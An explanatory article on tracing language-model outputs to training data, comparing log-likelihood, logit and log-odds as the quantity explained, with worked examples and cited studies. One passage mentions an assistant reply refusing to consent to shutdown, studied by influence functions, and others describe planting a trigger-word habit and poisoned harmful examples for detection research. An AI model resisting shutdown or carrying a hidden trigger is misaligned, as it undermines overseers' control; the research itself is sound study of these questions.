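# Tracing text generated by language models to training data, with its log-likelihood as the quantity explained

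## What it means to trace generated text to training data

Training data attribution is the task of estimating how much each piece of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. For a language model, the task is usually to find which training documents made a piece of generated text likely, such as a completed sentence or an answer to a question. A developer may want to find the source of an error, a publisher may want credit, and a researcher may want to know whether the model is reciting a passage or has generalised from many. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call this a "fundamental open problem".

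For example, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) took the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington." They searched the training data of a model with 52 billion parameters for passages that made this completion more likely. One influential passage is about the Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789. It mentions "President George Washington", but the part they print does not say that he was the first president.

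### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

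A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probabilities it outputs for a given input. Training sets their values. The training program runs the model over a document and checks the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

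The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, then repeats this many times with other documents. Each document therefore affects the finished model only through its contribution to these steps. The changes from all the steps add up in the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which document caused which change.

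The loss calculation also measures how strongly a model favours a particular completion. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that joins the prompt x and the completion y, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probability of each completion token given everything before it.

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

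Suppose, with invented numbers, that the completion "George Washington." consists of three tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.5. The probability of the whole completion is their product, 0.285. The log-likelihood is the sum of their natural logarithms, about −1.255. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss summed over the completion's tokens.

### The counterfactual question

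A document's contribution to a generated text is usually defined by comparing the model with a hypothetical one trained without that document. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask, "what would happen if we did not have this training point?" For a language model, answering this would mean training once on the full data D and once on D without document d, then comparing the log-likelihood of the same completion under the two sets of parameters θ.

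$$\Delta(d) = \log p(y \mid x;\, \theta_{D}) - \log p(y \mid x;\, \theta_{D \setminus d})$$

A positive difference means that the document made the completion more likely. If the log-likelihood of "George Washington." were −1.255 with the Thanksgiving passage in the data and −1.262 without it, the passage would have contributed 0.007, and removing it would lower the completion's probability from 28.5 to 28.3 per cent. Almost every reader would see the same answer either way. Influence in this sense is a matter of degree, so a document can influence a completion even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

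Grosse and colleagues instead ask how the model's behaviour would change if someone added a given sequence to the training set. For very small changes in a document's weight, a first-order approximation holds, so adding and removing have equal and opposite effects. For larger changes, the effects can differ in size. Removing one of many copies of a biography of Washington may not change the model's behaviour, even though adding the first copy may have changed it considerably.

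Retraining a large model without a document rarely reveals that document's effect on the output. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls repeated retraining with modified datasets prohibitively expensive. Training also has random elements, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data give different models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, report that a model trained without one data point is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several retrained models. The effect of one document can be smaller than the noise. Most methods for large models therefore estimate the effect from the finished model or from saved stages of its training. The best known, the influence function, does so with two gradients and a correction for curvature.

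### The choices behind a score

Deng and colleagues break every attribution method down into three choices: the model behaviour to explain, the training entities (pieces of data) to score, and the influence measure, which defines what a score means.

One must express the behaviour as a number computed from the model, called the target quantity. It may be the loss on one example, the loss on a whole test set, or how a loss changes during training. For language models that generate text token by token, the survey lists the negative log-likelihood as a common target, alongside a margin borrowed from classification. In the small example, the target could cover the whole completion "George Washington." or only the surname.

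Most studies score individual training samples, but the unit can be smaller or larger. Deng and colleagues list work on single tokens, on broader semantic structures such as key phrases, on groups of samples and on entire domains. For the completion about Washington, the unit might be the word "George" in the Thanksgiving passage, the passage itself, every copy of one biography, or all the encyclopedia articles together. A developer looking for a faulty document and a publisher negotiating over an archive need different units. Deng and colleagues also note that the effect of removing a group of samples need not equal the sum of their individual scores, and that for some methods, including influence functions, theory does not justify assuming that it does.

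The choice of influence measure determines what is compared. Influence functions approximate the effect of removing one document. Another family of measures, which includes the Shapley value from game theory, averages the effect of adding a document to many different subsets of the data. Methods based on training dynamics follow the model through saved checkpoints, and simulators fit a substitute that takes less compute and predicts how the model would behave after training on a given selection of data. These methods measure different things, so their correct answers can differ. If the data contains two identical biographies, either of which would be enough to teach the model the name, removing one changes nothing. The leave-one-out score of each is therefore zero, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them.

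In all these families, a larger absolute score means a stronger influence, and the sign gives its direction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score to one whose removal should raise it. The same sign can mean opposite things in different papers, because some differentiate the log-likelihood and others the loss, and a document that raises the log-likelihood lowers the loss.

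Since the measures mostly work with any target quantity, a researcher can combine the choices rather freely. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could select whichever method supports the claim of influence they want to make, after other methods have given negative results. A claim that a document influenced an answer is incomplete unless it specifies which number, which unit and which measure it refers to.

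### From one label to a whole text

Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning and studied classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. An image of a handwritten digit has ten possible labels, and the loss on the right one is the obvious quantity to explain. The setting was also small enough to check the estimates by retraining. For a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 digit images, Koh and Liang took one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed these one at a time, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

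Generating a single token is a kind of classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels, but a completion is a sequence of tokens, so the number of possibilities multiplies with each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token completions. There is also no single correct answer, since "George Washington", "General Washington" and "George Washington, who took office in 1789" would all do. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluating language models: the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

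*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sets out two quantities that could replace the loss on the right label. One is the change in the loss on the original output when a document is left out of training, and the other is the change in the output itself. In the paper's example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without some document answered "3,475,000 meters", the meaning would be the same, so the document would not count as a contributor under the paper's test of meaning. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim would no longer follow from the new answer, so the document would count.

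Comparing the outputs of the original and retrained models is closer to what most people mean by the question, and Worledge and colleagues recommend it for future work. They also observe that existing methods use the loss, which is more practical. Because text is discrete, a tiny change in the parameters normally leaves the most probable token unchanged and provides no useful gradient. Comparing outputs would therefore require obtaining the retrained model and looking at what it writes. The log-likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, and it can be computed in one run of the model for any text, including text that a person supplies. It is also the loss with its sign reversed, so the formulas for classifiers carry over almost unchanged. Grosse and colleagues accordingly defined their target quantity as the log-probability of the completion given the prompt.

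Log-likelihood is an imperfect substitute for the text because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, a loss does not convey what the output means. Suppose that removing a document shifts some probability from "George Washington." to "General George Washington." The log-likelihood of the original completion falls, so the document receives a positive score, even though the model would still name the same man. This is a serious problem for someone tracing a fact, but a minor one for someone tracing a copied sentence, who cares about the wording.

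Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. By their account, the largest models in earlier applications were vision models with 300 million. To work at the larger scale, they accepted several restrictions. They studied pretrained models without the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they computed influence through only one type of layer. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed passages more influential than those they show.

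*Assert, don't describe* (2026) mentions two later methods: TrackStar (2024), which compares gradients in models with billions of parameters, and MAGIC (2025), which carries the gradient calculation back through the entire training process. Deng and colleagues report that TrackStar has covered more than 160 billion tokens of training text with a model of 8 billion parameters. Berdoz and colleagues work in reverse, adjusting the model towards the generated text and away from it, then measuring how the loss on each training sample changes.

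### Other meanings of attribution

The word "attribution" also covers work that explains an output by the words of the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines this as finding the parts of the input sequence that influence the generated sequence. Such work can explain the same quantity as above; *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) divides responsibility for the output's summed log-probability among the input tokens. In the running example, such a method should give weight to "first", because replacing it with "second" would likely change the completion to John Adams. This explains how a trained model uses its prompt, but not where the association between the office and the name came from. Studying that requires keeping the prompt fixed and varying the training data.

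A privacy researcher may only want to know whether a given document was in the training set. This yes-or-no question is called membership inference. In attribution, the training set is normally known, and the goal is to estimate how much each part of it influenced the generated text.

Tracing text to training data is most easily confused with finding documents that support a claim. Worledge and colleagues call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. An encyclopedia article which states that Washington was the first president corroborates the completion, even if its author wrote it after training ended and it could not have influenced the model. The same documents would corroborate the completion if another model had produced it, whereas contributions depend on the particular model and its training data. A document may both support a completion and have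 influenced it, but it may also have done only one of these.

Research papers do not always distinguish finding a document that supports an answer from measuring how training on that document changed the answer's likelihood. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) describes its subject as training data attribution, but it rewards methods for finding the source that supports an answer. The researchers trained nine language models further on a corpus named FakeWiki, so that the sources were known, and included decoy documents that keep a source's topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. Their trained ranking model achieved an average recall of 52.2 per cent among the ten top-ranked documents, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best ordinary retrieval method. The decoys make this a good test of whether a method can tell support from resemblance, but the test does not measure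 how far the likelihood of the answer would fall if the source had been missing from training.

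## Fixing the text to be explained and measuring its likelihood

Scoring training documents requires first choosing the text to be explained. For a prompt x and a completion y of T tokens, Grosse and colleagues use the log-likelihood introduced above, written here as a function f of the model's parameters θ.

$$f(\theta) = \log p(y \mid x;\, \theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)$$

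Suppose that the model gives the three tokens of a completion probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Third | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| Whole completion | 0.0045 | −5.404 |

The third token supplies 85 per cent of the total, and its log-probability can also increase the most. A document that made the first token certain would add only 0.105 to f, while one that raised the third token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would add 0.693. A surprising name or number can therefore affect the sum more than several words that almost any model would predict.

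### Scoring a text without writing it again

To compute f, a program runs the model on the finished text without generating anything new. At each position, the program records the probability the model assigns to the actual word, and keeps that word in the input even if another word had a higher probability. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

Each token's probability therefore depends on the tokens before it. In "George Washington.", the model predicts "Washington" given "George". A document about Washington's childhood that never mentions the presidency can still raise f, because it makes "Washington" more likely after "George". The probability of "George" depends more directly on the question.

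Computing the log-likelihood f requires access to the model's probabilities, and computing its gradient also requires the parameters. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial model APIs do not expose log-probabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot compute f for those models.

### The model's answer, the right answer or a wrong one

The completion can be the model's own output or text that someone else wrote. If a model names Thomas Jefferson as the first president, a developer can compute the likelihood of "Thomas Jefferson." and look for documents that made the mistake more likely. The developer can also use the likelihood of "George Washington." to look for documents that made the right answer more likely, though not enough for the model to give it. Researchers who take every completion from an answer key will sometimes explain text that their model would hardly ever produce.

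Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text, and had it complete short factual statements. In most tests, they explained the correct answer, whether or not the model gave it. In a separate analysis, they instead explained the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions, retrieving the ten highest-scoring passages for each.

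For 28.5 per cent of the wrong answers, they found passages that entailed the answer, that is, supported it as a factual claim. Many of these answers were correct alternatives to the answer key. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the key had "comedian", and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the key had Australia. Gervais is both, and both countries have a Victoria Park. The 28.5 per cent therefore does not measure the share of errors caused by false statements in the training data.

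Only 7.1 per cent of the passages retrieved for the wrong answers entailed those answers. A much larger share matched just part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information. When asked which language "Présent" belongs to, it answered English, and one of the top passages repeats a website notice that an entry is "only available in" English and various other languages. A developer who deleted such passages would remove ordinary web text rather than a false claim about French. The entailment figures are approximate because a language model made the judgements. In a manual check of 200 passages, Chang and colleagues found a false positive rate of 13 per cent and a false negative rate of 11 per cent.

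### The whole reply or one span

Chang and colleagues sum the gradient over the completion's tokens and leave out the prompt's. Each completion token's probability is still conditional on the prompt, but a document's score doesn't increase for making the prompt more likely. If the sum included the prompt about the first president, any passage containing "the United States was" could score well.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers asked models questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct, and wanted to know which training data had shaped the stated confidence. However, they computed the loss over the question q, the answer a, the request r for a probability and the stated confidence c together, so the log-likelihood has four parts,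 one for each.

$$\log p(q,a,r,c) = \log p(q) + \log p(a \mid q) + \log p(r \mid q,a) + \log p(c \mid q,a,r)$$

Only the last term concerns the stated confidence. Xia and colleagues compared how often training examples about the question's subject outscored examples about expressing confidence. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.78 with the stated confidence in the sequence and 0.75 without it, and for a model with 7 billion, it was 1.42 and 1.41. Since removing the stated confidence barely changed the ratios, the scores probably reflect mostly the question, the answer and the request. Xia and colleagues instead interpret the small differences as a sign that the method is robust. The last term alone would have been a better quantity to explain.

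Long replies pose a similar problem even after the prompt is left out. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed 97 harmful training examples into more than 41,000 harmless ones and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. They then used the model's harmful replies to search for the harmful examples. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 4.7 per cent, where 100 per cent is perfect detection. It rose to 52.0 per cent when they replaced the replies with a small set of training examples they had already identified as harmful.

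Pan and colleagues blame the ordinary words in the replies. In a second dataset, the gradients of single words such as "and", "the" and "on" gave detection scores of 0.04 to 0.07, while "poison", "commit" and "weapon" gave 0.13 to 0.27. The harmful words had stronger signals, but the ordinary words outnumbered them. Detection also improved when they kept only the most useful tokens, but they chose those tokens by checking which ones retrieved known harmful examples, which isn't possible with an unlabelled dataset.

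When known harmful examples are used as the target, the scores also identify training data that affects the model in a similar way to those examples, and no longer explain a particular reply. This substitution was unnecessary for short outputs in a test where the answers were one-word occupations. Using the model's own answers as targets gave detection scores of 0.47 and 0.53 for two models, while a method that compared text embeddings scored 0.09.

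For a long reply, a researcher can instead select the tokens from position a to position b and explain only those.

$$f_{\text{span}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)$$

A researcher should score a span where the model produced it, conditioning on the earlier part of the reply, rather than attach the span directly to the prompt. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that this context matters. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own sampled responses, to strengthen a planted habit of writing "QZXBT" when the prompt contained "frobnitz". The gradient over a whole response did not reliably reveal the habit, because only a few tokens expressed it. The gradient for the planted word alone had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses, but only −0.11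 to 0.00 with a target that put the word at the start of an artificial reply. The pattern held in all three training runs, but they used one model of 1.5 billion parameters and one nonsense word.

### When another model wrote the text

One model can also compute the likelihood of text that another model wrote, as Grosse and colleagues did for many of their examples. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the replies, including one in which it refused to consent to being shut down. The researchers then computed influence for four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, all smaller than the model behind the assistant.

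Grosse and colleagues therefore describe their results as showing which sequences helped make a response part of the "initial repertoire" available to fine-tuning. They do not claim to explain why the finished assistant gave one response rather than another. Suppose that a pretrained model gives a refusal a probability of one in a million and fine-tuning raises it to one in two. Influence computed on the pretrained model helps explain the initial probability, but it does not cover the fine-tuning that raised it. The models studied were also smaller than the one that wrote the replies, and the results varied with size. For the shutdown reply, the most influential passages for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with it, whereas those for the largest shared its theme. The researchers say they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the model that wrote the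 replies.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, trace a fine-tuned model's output back through fine-tuning and pretraining. They take the gradient of the output's likelihood in the fine-tuned model, correct it for the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and then the pretraining loss, and compare the result with a document's gradient in the pretrained model. They extended the method that Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* to language models whose parameters all change during fine-tuning, and report that their version beat the single-stage method on a test of tracing facts.

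The two-stage formula assumes that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. Bao and colleagues represent this by adding a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters, which was not part of the original training. They also treat fine-tuning as minimising a loss on a fixed set of examples, so the method does not directly cover assistants trained by reinforcement learning on their own samples.

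### Sum, mean and probability

Some researchers use the mean log-likelihood per token, f/T, and others use the probability of the whole text, p = exp(f). For a single completion, this choice does not affect which documents rank highest, because the influence function is linear in the gradient of the target quantity, and the gradients of f, f/T and p differ only by a positive constant factor.

$$\nabla\!\left(\frac{f}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\,\nabla f, \qquad \nabla p = \nabla e^{f} = p\,\nabla f$$

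In the three-token example, T is 3 and p is 0.0045. Three documents with invented scores would keep their order.

| Document | Score for the sum | Score for the mean | Score for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.000270 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000135 |
| C | −0.012 | −0.004 | −0.000054 |

If a method divides each gradient by its length, as TrackStar does, the constant cancels and the three columns become identical. A researcher who ranks documents by absolute effect needs to take more care with large changes. Doubling a probability and halving it change its logarithm by equal and opposite amounts, but doubling changes the probability itself by twice as much as halving does.

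The constants matter once a researcher combines several completions into one target. With summed log-likelihoods, a completion of 300 tokens contributes a hundred times as many terms as one of three tokens, and may largely determine the ranking. If each completion's log-likelihood is averaged over its tokens, both completions have the same nominal weight. If the researcher adds probabilities instead, the longer completion would usually contribute almost nothing, because the product of 300 token probabilities is tiny.

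Comparisons between prompts raise the same issue. Suppose that further training on retrieved documents raises one completion's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 and another's from 0.001 to 0.003. The first completion dominates an average of the raw changes (0.05 and 0.002), but the second dominates an average of the relative changes (10 and 200 per cent). Chang and colleagues average raw changes in probability when they test their method, whereas Berdoz and colleagues first divide each change by the original likelihood. A figure of 2 per cent in the first paper is therefore on a different scale from one of 100 per cent in the second.

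The summed log-likelihood has units that are easy to interpret. Grosse and colleagues explain that an influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the document would multiply the completion's probability by e, or about 2.7. In the example, the probability would rise from 0.0045 to about 0.012. In the eight cases they plotted, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The completions were far too improbable for one such document to account for them, so they conclude that the model learned the completions from many documents together. Dividing the log-likelihood by the completion's length would hide this, since an influence of 1 on a 50-token completion would become 0.02.

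### One wording among many

All these versions of the target quantity are computed for one exact string. Explaining why a model made a claim would require the total probability of all completions that express it. If C is the set of those completions, the gradient of the logarithm of their total probability is a weighted average of the gradients of their individual log-likelihoods, where each weight is that completion's share of the total probability.

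$$\nabla \log \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} w_y\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x), \qquad w_y = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in C} p(y' \mid x)}$$

The likelihood of one wording is a good substitute if that wording holds most of the probability, or if the gradients of the other wordings point in similar directions. The first condition may hold for a short name after a prompt that leaves little choice, but it almost certainly does not hold for a paragraph. Nobody can list every paraphrase. A researcher could sample completions and keep those with the right meaning, but sorting them raises the Key Problem that Biderman and colleagues describe.

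The evidence on the second condition is discouraging. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rendered questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, and compared the gradients of the answers across eight models. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. Gradients from the same benchmark in different classes of format had a similarity of about zero.

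The effect appeared in practice in LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by comparing gradients. For a target with multiple-choice answers, LESS selected examples answered with a letter at 3.7 times their share of the available data. A researcher who explains the answer "B" may therefore retrieve other examples answered with a letter, but may retrieve entirely different ones if the same answer is written as a sentence.

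Wording may matter less for prose from a large model than the format experiment suggests. "B" and a JSON object differ much more than two ordinary paraphrases do, and Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples with one another, not pretraining documents with generated prose. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence became more robust to changes of style, and even of language, as models grew. A researcher can check this by scoring a few paraphrases and seeing whether the same documents rank highest for each.

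### Sampled text

A program often adjusts the model's probabilities before picking a token. The most common adjustment is the temperature τ, which changes the probability of each token v in the vocabulary.

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the output has a probability of 1 under the sampling rule. That probability provides no useful gradient, and neither does comparing outputs. The unadjusted log-likelihood does, which is a good reason to use it even though it does not reflect the probability with which the program produced the text.

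The distribution used to sample a text can differ considerably from the model's unadjusted distribution. Berdoz and colleagues attribute whole sentences that their model generated, whereas earlier work often used short answers written by people. For their test on encyclopedia text, they sampled from the 50 most probable tokens at temperature 1 and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the text less likely to recur. They then computed the likelihood with the unadjusted model. If the penalty leads to a word that the model gave a probability of only 0.01, that word can dominate the log-likelihood, as the third token does in the example above. The highest-scoring documents may then explain a word that was chosen partly because of the sampling settings. The researchers left the penalty out for literary text, where they were studying style.

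Another run would also produce a different text. Averaging over many samples doesn't solve this without some selection. If the samples come from the unadjusted model, the average gradient of their log-likelihoods approaches zero, because the probabilities of all possible completions always add up to 1, so no document can raise them all.

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = 0$$

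An average is useful only if its samples have something in common, such as a claim or an error. Even then, results from one set of samples may be misleading. Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the same saved model and again tested whether gradient scores ranked those with the planted word above those without it. The result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance.

### Long reasoning before an answer

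Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. If r is the trace and a is the final answer, the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms.

$$\log p(r, a \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that a trace of 4,000 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, and that its last line states the result. The log-likelihood of the trace is then −1,200, while that of the answer given the trace may be only −0.02, since the model just has to repeat the result. Attributing the answer alone would favour documents from which the model learned to copy its conclusion, and attributing the trace and answer together would mix the decisive step with thousands of routine words. The probability of the answer without a fixed trace would be closer to what most people want to explain, but it is a sum over every trace the model might have written.

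One could instead target the step where the result first appears. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to look for important steps. It divides a trace into units and estimates how each unit's log-probability depends on earlier units. The method attributes steps to other steps rather than to training data, but a researcher could use it to choose a span before searching the training set.

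In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain accuracy, which has no useful gradient because an answer is either right or wrong. They instead used the log-likelihood of correct answers as their target. To avoid relying on any single solution, they averaged it over 100 problems that the model had solved. They did not divide by the length of each answer, so longer answers contribute more terms.

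Judging by the scores, hard mathematics problems and easy programming tasks were the most helpful training data. Kou and colleagues changed the mix accordingly and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model again. Its accuracy rose from 10 to 20 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, and from 33.8 to 35.3 per cent on a programming benchmark. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the first gain is about three problems. The results give some support to using likelihood as a stand-in for accuracy over a group of problems, but they do not show that likelihood can identify the source of a particular step in one solution.

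## Choosing between log-likelihood, logit and log-odds

Some researchers explain a token's logit (the raw score before the softmax) or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, instead of its log-probability. The three quantities are given below, where z_v is the logit of token v and y is the token whose probability we want to explain.

$$\text{logit} = z_y, \qquad \log p = z_y - \log\sum_{v} e^{z_v}, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_y - \log\sum_{v\neq y} e^{z_v}$$

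Suppose a vocabulary contains only "Washington", "Jefferson" and "Adams", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. "Washington" has a probability of 0.665, a log-probability of −0.408 and log-odds of 0.687. Adding 5 to all three logits raises the logit of "Washington" to 7 but leaves every probability unchanged, so the log-probability and log-odds also stay the same.

For improbable tokens, log-probability and log-odds are almost the same. At a probability of 0.01, they are −4.605 and −4.595. At 0.99, they differ widely, at −0.010 and 4.595, because log-probability cannot rise above zero while log-odds have no upper limit.

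### How the gradients are related

Log-probability and log-odds both depend on the parameters only through p, so the chain rule connects their gradients.

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

The two right-hand sides differ only by a factor of 1 − p.

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

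The gradients therefore point in the same direction, but the log-probability's gradient shrinks towards zero as the token's probability approaches one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity from the logits. In the three-token example, each number would change at the following rates if one logit rose slightly.

| Logit that rises | Log-probability of "Washington" | Log-odds of "Washington" | Logit of "Washington" |
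|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.335 | 1 | 1 |
| "Jefferson" | −0.245 | −0.731 | 0 |
| "Adams" | −0.090 | −0.269 | 0 |

Each log-probability entry is 1 − p, or 0.335, times the corresponding log-odds entry. Yu and colleagues also prove that the log-odds column has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. This bound applies to gradients with respect to the logits. The length of the gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits at that position.

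### Why the raw logit differs

With respect to the logits, the gradient of the target token's logit is zero for every competing token, so it points in a different direction from the gradient of the log-probability. With respect to the parameters, the log-probability's gradient is the gradient of the target's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients over the whole vocabulary.

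$$\nabla \log p = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

Suppose that training on a list of early presidents raises the logit of "Washington" by 0.2 and that of "Jefferson" by 0.5. The list gets a positive score if the target quantity is the logit. To first order, however, the log-probability of "Washington" falls by 0.055, because 0.335 × 0.2 is less than 0.245 × 0.5.

The model's choice of token depends only on the differences between logits. A training document that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the output, but it can still get a high score when the logit is the quantity explained. The logit alone is therefore a poor choice for explaining why a model wrote something.

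### Answers of one token

For a one-token answer, the gradients of the log-likelihood and the log-odds differ only by a constant factor, so the two quantities rank training documents identically as long as the documents' own gradients stay the same. If the answer has a probability of 0.99, each document's score for the log-odds is 100 times its score for the log-likelihood.

A first-order score ranks training data the same way for log-probability and probability, because it uses a single gradient at the trained parameters, where the gradients of the two quantities differ only by a constant factor. The rankings can differ when a method adds up gradients from several points. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ranked prompt tokens by their importance to generated tokens and found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the rankings for log-probability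 and for probability. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients at many points between a blank input and the real prompt. The generated token's probability changes along the way, so the factor between the gradients also changes and does not cancel. The factor would also vary in a training-data method that adds up scores from several saved checkpoints, because the model's confidence usually differs between them.

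### Answers of several tokens

The log-likelihood gradient of a longer completion is the sum of its tokens' log-odds gradients, each multiplied by its own factor. The factors are largest for the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t (1-p_t)\,\nabla \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

For a completion of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.2, the gradient of the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of the tokens' log-odds gradients, with weights of 0.01 and 0.8. If the target is instead the sum of the two log-odds, both weights are 1. The choice of target can therefore reverse the ranking of two documents, as the following invented effects show.

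| Document | Effect on log-odds of the 0.99 token | Effect on log-odds of the 0.2 token | Score for summed log-odds | Score for log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.040 |

Document A mostly raises the probability of a token that was already almost certain. If the question is why the model was likely to write the text, document B should rank higher. Increasing the log-odds of the 0.99 token by 1 would raise its probability to 0.996 and make the completion 0.6 per cent more likely. The same increase for the 0.2 token would raise its probability to 0.405 and double the completion's probability.

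The sum of the tokens' log-odds is also harder to interpret than the log-likelihood. In this example the sum is 3.21, which is the log-odds of an event with a probability of 96 per cent, but the model gives the completion a probability of only 19.8 per cent. The log-odds of the whole completion, treated as one event, are −1.40. By the same identity, their gradient is the log-likelihood gradient divided by 1 − 0.198, so they rank documents exactly as the log-likelihood does. The rankings differ only when a researcher sums the log-odds of the individual tokens.

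Summed log-odds would give the surname in "George Washington" as much weight as the first name, even if the model was almost certain of the surname after "George". Log-likelihood is therefore the better choice for tracing the fact.

The case for log-odds is stronger for tracing a passage that the model recites. After a few words, the model may give every token a probability of 0.999, and the log-likelihood then gives each of those tokens a weight of 0.001. As a result, the highest-scoring documents may mainly explain how the passage starts. With summed log-odds, the later tokens still count, but the sum no longer measures the probability of the text.

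### Why TRAK uses log-odds

Log-odds entered training data attribution through *TRAK*, for a different reason. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) wanted a target close to a linear function of the parameters. Their method treats a neural network as a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of its inputs. Logistic regression has a well-tested formula from 1981 for the effect of removing one training example.

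The reduction starts by writing the cross-entropy loss in terms of the log-odds, for which m (for margin) is a convenient symbol.

$$-\log p = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a logistic regression whose output is m. Park and colleagues then replace m with its linear approximation around the trained parameters θ*.

$$m(\theta) \approx m(\theta^*) + \nabla m(\theta^*)^\top (\theta - \theta^*)$$

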